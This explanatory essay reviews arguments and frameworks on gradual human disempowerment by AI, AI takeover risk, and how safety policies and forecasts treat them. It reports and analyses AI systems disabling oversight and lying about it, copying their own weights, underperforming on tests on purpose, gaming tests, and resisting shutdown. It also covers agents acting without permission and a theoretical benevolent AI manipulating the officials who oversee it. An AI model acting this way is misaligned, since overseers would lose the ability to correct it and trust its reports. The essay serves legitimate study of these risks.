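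Good advice also has to reach enough people. If half of the relevant governments let their AI systems negotiate a treaty against reckless delegation and the other half refuse, the race continues. One of Kulveit's co-authors said in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post that even fully aligned personal representatives won't necessarily solve such collective-action problems in people's favour. In a partial concession, co-author Duvenaud has said that gradual disempowerment may be an extension of the alignment problem, and that AI systems aligned with a person or organisation would at some point start working on it.

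Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own view. In it, companies know how to make AI truthful but sell systems that flatter, because customers prefer flattery. The companies don't want to admit this, so in time even their owners have no adviser who will tell them the truth. Governments choose systems that justify their rivalry with other governments. A few people still insist on honest AI and invest wisely, but they own less than 1% of the world's wealth, and everyone else takes their warnings as an insult.

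Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. It also fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that conversations that seemed to mislead users received above-average ratings. Davidson still thinks it unlikely, because customers will demand truthful answers wherever they can check them, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects.

Greenblatt and Davidson make a good case that some people would keep power if alignment were solved, but they offer much less reassurance to everyone else. A company's owners could follow excellent advice while millions of former employees had no say in what the company did. Davidson accepts this, and thinks the process Kulveit and colleagues describe could concentrate power without anyone deliberately seizing it.

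### Can goodness compete?

Greenblatt's reply to the two-team model relies on what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, an agent with good values can copy whatever its rivals do to gain resources and differ only in how it finally uses them. Joseph Carlsmith questioned this assumption in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*.

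Carlsmith separates the work people do from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but it still serves what the parents care about. Similarly, if AI systems worked for human values, those values could shape the future even after human workers could no longer compete. This leaves open whether the values themselves would be a handicap.

Some competition makes everyone worse off, as when two countries build huge arsenals that neither wanted. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this kind, because all sides have a reason to agree to stop and better technology may help them do it. He worries more about rivals he calls "locusts", which want growth for its own sake. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy that strategy without destroying what they were competing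 for. They couldn't negotiate an end to the race either, because the locust likes racing.

More ordinary differences could matter sooner. An AI that refuses to lie may lose a contract to one that is willing to, and an AI that has to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness its rivals lack. These disadvantages depend partly on the rules, though. Where courts reliably punish fraud, for example, a dishonest company may do worse than an honest one.

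Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to prevent some kinds of competitors from arising or growing strong. He finds this frightening because it could mean limits on reproduction, technology or military power, and whoever enforced them could become a tyrant. His argument is about the very long run and assumes that a good future needs powerful agents who care about good things. It gives a reason to doubt that solving alignment would be enough, but little reason to expect a loss this century.

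### A benevolent AI might still weaken human control

These arguments all involve competition. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a single AI with the right goal could have a reason to hollow out human control even without pressure from rivals.

Suppose an AI runs the health service of a country of 50 million people, and its goal is their welfare. Five hundred officials can override it. If they never do, its expected result is *X*, but there is a probability *v* that they will, which would lower the result by *L* on average. The expected result is therefore *X* − *vL*, and the AI can improve it by reducing *v*. Killing people would defeat its goal, but it could reduce *v* by choosing which reports the officials see, or by making itself so useful that nobody dares to interfere, and patients might be healthier as a result.

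Manipulation may harm the officials, and an AI that cares about welfare should count that harm. But the officials are only one in 100,000 of the population. Even if they lost all of their welfare, the national total would fall by just 0.001%, assuming everyone had started with an equal share. If fewer overrides raised the total by more than that, manipulation would increase welfare overall, and people would still have an off-switch but never use it.

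Overseers can also stop intervening for a good reason, which is that they can see the AI behaves well. Clark calls this trust and the other case capture. The two can look identical from outside. In principle, one could tell them apart by asking whether the AI would lose anything if the overseers were guaranteed an accurate view of its conduct, since under trust it would lose nothing.

The argument assumes that the AI weighs everything on a single scale and sees no benefit in having officials correct its understanding of its goal or its mistakes in pursuing it. A system that expected officials to catch some of its errors would have a reason to keep them well informed. The argument also assumes that having a say in how one is governed isn't part of everyone's welfare. If it is, manipulating 500 officials would harm all 50 million people. And if officials almost never overrode the AI, it would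 gain too little from manipulation to make it worthwhile. Clark therefore shows that some benevolent systems could have an incentive to manipulate officials, but doesn't show that any system has acted on it.

### Making human power the goal

An obvious response is to give AI the goal of protecting people's power as well as their welfare. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, work out what such a goal could look like. Their system doesn't try to guess what anyone actually wants. It considers many goals a person might have and estimates *C*, the chance that the person would reach each one, reduced for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

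*I* = log₂ Σ *C*²

where the sum covers all the possible goals. Someone who can immediately and reliably achieve any one of four goals has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. With only a 50% chance for each goal, they have log₂ (4 × 0.25), or 0 bits, so the measure strongly favours options people can count on.

Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power using a formula that gives the most weight to those who have least, with a setting that controls how strongly it favors them. At one value of this setting, no increase in the power of three people who started with 1 bit each can make up for taking away another person's last real choice, which lowers that person from 1 bit to 0. An AI with this goal would have little reason to help a dictator.

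They analyse how the system would behave in some very simple situations. If people gave the wrong order 10% of the time, it might ask for confirmation once before acting. It would make binding promises, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it too much. But it would mostly disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate.

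The last two results are a problem for anyone who wants to protect human control, because people could gain power over their lives in general while losing power over the AI. Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since it would happen only when it increased human power by their measure. They also suggest adding a penalty for deception. Their approach assumes that the AI has an accurate model of the world and of how people behave, and so far it is supported only by mathematics and toy examples. Someone would also have to choose to build such a system while competitors sold systems designed only to make money.

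### Must a handover be a loss?

Davidson disputes the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an aligned AI could be better in all these respects. It might give people more of what they want than deciding for themselves would. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. But he first wants strong evidence of deep alignment, which nobody has for any system in 2026.

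Some people would welcome AI as humanity's successor even if it didn't serve human wishes. They argue that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people today regret the decline of the aristocracy. But that decline spread power among many more people whose lives clearly mattered. A future run by AI would be comparable only if the AI systems had valuable experiences or aims, and nobody knows whether they would. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of seeking too much control over the values of the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort. Although every generation shapes its children, most people would object to one that tried to fix its descendants' values permanently.

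Davidson also warns that the idea of welcome successors could spread because it comforts people who profit from giving their influence away, whether or not the successors deserve it.

Others think that governing ourselves is valuable even if we do it badly. They can appeal to Pettit's view that even a kind master dominates people. Clark raises the possible objection that if people never want to use their power to overrule an AI, they seem to lose nothing when that power stops working. The answer depends on why they don't use it. Voters who leave a good government in office for decades are still in charge, unless the government has arranged for them never to hear of a reason to remove it.

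The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more favorable to a handover, because it treats authority as legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have. Someone who follows a doctor's orders gets healthier, as they wanted to, and gives up little. But patients can change doctors. Alexis de Tocqueville feared a mild and caring government that would keep its citizens in "perpetual childhood", and contrasted it with parents, who prepare their children to manage without them. Davidson's ten-year-old will eventually grow up and take over, but people never would under a permanent handover to AI.

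## How catastrophic-risk analyses count and estimate disempowerment

Governments and AI companies have to decide now which dangers to look for, how to measure them and when to act, even though philosophers haven't agreed on whether a handover to AI would be a loss. The main documents they use for these decisions cover AI takeover in some detail, mention rule by a few people in passing, and barely address a slow loss of human influence.

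### What the main documents cover

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on general-purpose AI with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI systems that can undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the chance. A footnote limits the discussion to "active" loss of control and refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy for the "passive" kind, in which people undermine their own control by relying on AI for important decisions. The passive kind is much closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

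The autonomy chapter is mostly about individuals, such as doctors who got worse at finding tumours unaided after months of working with AI, or people who become dependent on a chatbot. A chapter on jobs mentions that AI may shift income from workers to owners, but doesn't discuss how this would affect workers' political influence. The writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, as well as Davidson, Hadshar and Kasirzadeh, so the omission is more likely due to a lack of evidence than to unfamiliarity with the question. The report reviews evidence, and there is still little about whole societies losing influence to AI.

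Part of the review is out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents couldn't yet operate on their own for as long as a loss of control would require. Five months later, OpenAI's agents cooperated for days without permission.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most powerful models and names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code also has a longer list of risks to consider, including harm to democratic processes and the concentration of power. Each company sets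 measurable tiers of risk in advance. If it judges a model's risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the same four risks, and OpenAI describes it as a document about specific regulatory obligations. The company's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is narrower and tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". The 2025 version allows OpenAI to release a model with "high" capability if the safeguards are good enough.

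According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. A slow loss of influence could meet the last criterion, since it might be irreversible, but there is no agreed way to measure it. It also might not count as severe, because OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. If a country's people lost all their influence during an economic boom, the loss might not meet that definition.

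Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, making a later catastrophe much more likely. The fourth covers automated research. Models would cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, probably because of AI's own contribution.

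Anthropic's policy defines catastrophic risk to include existential threats, so permanent disempowerment would qualify, but none of its thresholds is designed to detect gradual disempowerment. The policy does address a possible coup from inside a company. Anthropic recommends that, once research is automated, every leading developer restrict what its own staff, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with its models.

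The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. It argues that if a careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. The two insurers who dismissed their reviewers reasoned the same way, and the remedy in both cases is a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model that can automate research but can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

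Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also discusses misaligned models that might undermine human control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues note in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026).

| Document | Dangers covered | Evidence used | Trigger for action | Slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
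| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Misuse, malfunctions including loss of control, effects on jobs and autonomy | Published studies and tests | None, because it makes no policy recommendations | A footnote, and partly the autonomy chapter |
| EU code, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Tests of models and their safeguards | Risk above the level the company has defined as acceptable | Not one of the four named risks, though the longer list has related ones |
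| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Capability and alignment tests, monitoring, pace of AI progress | Thresholds call for stronger safeguards; a much more capable model needs a new risk analysis | No threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improvement | Capability tests | "High" capability requires safeguards before release, "critical" during development too | No category |
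| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Early-warning tests of capability | A model approaching a critical level | No critical level |

Nearly all of the companies' triggers depend on what a model can do. If a thousand banks replaced their loan officers with a model that had passed every test, the replacement itself wouldn't set off any of these triggers. Anthropic says it deals with other dangers through its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations is research of that kind, but a study doesn't oblige anyone to act on its findings.

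### From AI races to "systemic" risk

In an influential 2023 overview, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sorted catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational failures and rogue AI. They placed disempowerment mainly under AI races, because they expected competition to rush companies and armies into handing more decisions to machines.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They treat AI races as a factor that worsens all three. They class political and economic disempowerment as systemic, along with mass unemployment and "enfeeblement", in which people grow too dependent on AI. They also sort risks by severity. A disaster is catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, while permanent disempowerment counts as existential.

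Disempowerment therefore gained a clearer place in the taxonomy and the highest severity, but it no longer had an obvious party responsible for it. Grey and Segerie point out that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across many people and organisations. This may help to explain why company policies leave disempowerment out, since each company writes a policy for its own models.

EU law uses "systemic risk" differently, to refer to large-scale harm from the most capable models. A biological weapon built with a chatbot's help would qualify, although Grey and Segerie would call it misuse. A company could assess all four systemic risks named in the code without studying unemployment or dependence.

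The categories also overlap. A coup carried out with obedient AI counts as misuse and, if it succeeds, also as a concentration of power. Adding separate estimates for the two categories would therefore count a successful coup twice.

### Should "loss of control" be about AI or about people?

Chin and colleagues object that most writing on loss of control never defines control. Such writing usually focuses on whether people can restrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues focus instead on whether people can still get what they want, and define control as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. Power over one thing isn't enough because, as they observe, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

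On their account, control has four requirements. Suppose a city uses AI to schedule appointments at its clinics and wants to shorten the waiting times. The council could lose control in any of these ways:

- It can't agree on a new goal when the old one stops making sense. Control requires being able to set goals and change them.
- The software reports misleading waiting times, so the council doesn't know that anything is wrong. Control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
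- The council sees the problem but no longer has enough staff to open another clinic. Control requires enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety.
- The contractor's system fills the day with short, profitable appointments. Control requires that the parts of an organisation have goals close enough to those of the whole.

The council can lose control without the AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues stress that disruption can be enough, and that AI far below superintelligence could cause such disruption. Their definition covers gradual disempowerment much better than the usual ones. It can also describe a coup, because they treat control as relative to a person or group, so the plotters can gain control while everyone else loses it.

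But they also accept that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. A commuter whose train doesn't come has lost a little control. A catastrophic-risk analysis would still need to specify how much control people lose, how many people lose it, and whether they could get it back. Because the definition includes the choice of goals, it also raises the question of what to think of people who happily achieve goals that a recommendation system has given them, though it doesn't settle it.

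An inspector using this definition would examine the city as well as its software. For instance, the inspector could ask the council to change its goal and check whether the clinics followed within a month.

### Evidence for each step

Sienicki and Sienicki treat an argument for existential catastrophe as a series of steps, each with barriers that might stop it. Evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the next. In a sudden disaster, the barriers include alignment, testing, containment, governance and emergency intervention, followed by whatever helps people survive and rebuild. They borrow the method from engineering, but they don't score the barriers or assign a probability to the outcome.

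Cotra's fear that agents might take over an AI company from within makes a good test case for a sudden pathway:

1. A group of agents pursues a goal that nobody intended. Investigators found this in the transcripts from July 2026.
2. Testing and containment fail. This also happened in July.
3. The agents keep themselves running in secret after their task is over. Nobody has observed this.
4. They gain control of the company's next systems, and then of the governments and armies that depend on those systems, before anyone can stop them. The support for this consists of forecasts and arguments.
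5. People never regain control. No experiment could show this in advance.

Step 4 has the weakest support. The agents would have to get past the company's staff, its rivals, its electricity suppliers and a government with soldiers. In July, Hugging Face cut off their access. Step 5 also lacks direct evidence, but it would be fairly plausible if step 4 had happened, because agents that controlled armies and factories could use them to stop people from taking control back.

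Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual pathway in which people hand important decisions to AI, then lose real influence, and finally lose any realistic way to regain it. The handover of decisions has begun on a modest scale. The evidence that people are losing influence is mixed, since the labour share of American income has fallen, but mostly for reasons other than AI.

The last step is the weakest here, because nobody has shown that a society that wanted to take back control of its decisions would be unable to. People in some Gulf monarchies have long lacked political influence, but that doesn't show that such a condition can't end. Failed attempts at reversal would be better evidence, for example if several governments tried to return automated services to human staff and found that the skills, the alternative suppliers and the legal powers had all gone. Even then, the loss would have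 to reach every major country to be permanent for humanity.

Several barriers may also share a flaw. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. If all three rely on one AI model, and there is a 5% chance that a flaw in it disables them all, the chance of total failure is at least fifty times as high.

Sienicki and Sienicki also separate existential outcomes that involve a civilization-scale catastrophe from those that don't:

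total risk = *p*(1 − *Q*) + *g*

Here *p* is the probability of such a catastrophe, *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent endpoint if one happens, and *g* is shorthand, not used in the original, for the probability of reaching a permanent endpoint without a catastrophe. Suppose *p* is 10%, *Q* is 80% and *g* is 3%. The total probability of a permanent endpoint is 5%, but an analyst who studied only catastrophes would report 2% (10% × 20%) and miss more than half of it. An analysis that excludes passive loss of control could make the same error.

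The recovery rate, *Q*, can also fall when the world becomes safer. With the same numbers, the 10% risk of catastrophe is made up of 8 percentage points for recoverable catastrophes and 2 for permanent ones. A safeguard that prevented three-quarters of the recoverable catastrophes and half of the permanent ones would leave 2 recoverable points and 1 permanent point. *Q* would then fall from 80% to 67%, even though the total risk of catastrophe would fall from 10% to 3%.

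### Why the estimates differ so much

In the largest well-known survey on this subject, from 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Different groups answered slightly different questions. In the group asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median answer was 5% and the average was about 16%. The median was also 5% in the group asked about the next 100 years. But in the group asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the average was about 19%.

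Those answers are inconsistent, because a disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of disaster caused by AI advances and so can't be more likely than the broader category. Perhaps people could imagine the narrower scenario more vividly. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, so concern was widespread, but the exact percentages clearly depend on the wording.

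All three questions also combined extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell from the answers how the researchers divided their concern between them. This matters a great deal. Suppose someone believes that this century has a 3% chance of ending in extinction, a 6% chance of leaving people alive but permanently without influence over a world run by AI, a 2% chance of permanent rule by a few people, and a 1% chance of irreversible collapse. These outcomes exclude one another, and the remaining 88% covers everything else. The same person would then give all of these answers:

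| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will humanity go extinct? | 3% |
| Will humanity go extinct or be permanently disempowered? | 9% |
| The same, if permanent rule by a few people counts as disempowerment | 11% |
| Will there be an existential catastrophe of any kind? | 12% |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in a 2022 tournament, and counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Its AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and its superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The experts' figure is lower than the 5% in the later survey, as expected for a narrower outcome, though the two studies asked different people. Both studies took place well before the AI agents of 2026.

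Duvenaud gave a far higher estimate, putting the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Wiblin's summary of their August 2025 interview. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which could happen while people were still alive. Duvenaud expects people to live in luxury for a long period first, while the machine economy grows around them. In this scenario, the danger comes when land or energy runs short and others begin to see an acre reserved for a few humans as "criminally decadent" because it could support millions of artificial minds.

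In the same interview, Duvenaud admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small share of the wealth forever, and called it plausible that they would. This is hard to reconcile with a figure as high as 70–80% unless people could keep their share and still lose much of what they value. Davidson considers a takeover much more likely than everyone losing power even though alignment is solved.

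Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026 of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. The estimate is much lower than Duvenaud's, but it covers a narrower outcome and a much shorter period. If a 10% risk continued in every decade until 2100, the total would be about 54%. Hubinger's estimate doesn't imply that total, because the risk might be concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people.

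Carlsmith's figure of more than 10% by 2070 also differs from these, because it covers disempowerment through AI systems that seek power. None of the estimates has a track record. It makes more sense to compare the pathways each person has in mind before comparing their percentages, as Sienicki and Sienicki recommend.

### What tests of a single model can detect

Tests can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what appeared to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers when it could.

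Reassuring test results are hard to interpret because leading models often detect that they are being tested. Some have scored worse on tests of dangerous abilities after learning that high scores would bring restrictions, and others exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. Researchers have begun to design tests for such behaviour, but training models against it can teach them to hide it from monitoring.

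A test can also be too small. Testing one agent in isolation would have missed the cooperation behind the attack on Hugging Face. Sienicki and Sienicki argue more generally that evaluators may approve each component separately and overlook what the components do together, or what a model can do once its owner gives it new tools and permissions.

No test of a model can show whether people could manage without it. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI to plan treatment. One keeps doctors who regularly practise without it and has a contract with a second supplier, while the other has dismissed those doctors and cancelled the contract. The model would get the same test results at both, but only the first hospital could realistically stop using it. Someone would have to test the hospitals to find this difference, perhaps by switching the system off for a day or by checking how often doctors overrule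 it and turn out to be right.

Such drills could also supply the more limited probabilities that Sienicki and Sienicki want researchers to measure. If staff notice a dangerous fault in time in 90% of drills and stop it in 80% of those, they succeed in 72% of all drills and fail in 28%. But a hospital that copes for a day may not cope for a year. It might also recover only because neighbouring hospitals could lend it staff, which they couldn't do if every hospital in the country had the same problem.

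Some researchers are trying to measure how much influence people are losing across a whole society. Wiblin mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track this. Another project trains language models only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, to see how well they predict what happened next. If they did well, researchers might trust similar models more when asking how a proposed policy would affect people's influence. Governments could use an index to set thresholds for action, as AI companies already do for dangerous capabilities. They would still have to agree on how much loss was too much and who would have to act, since no single company's model would have caused it.
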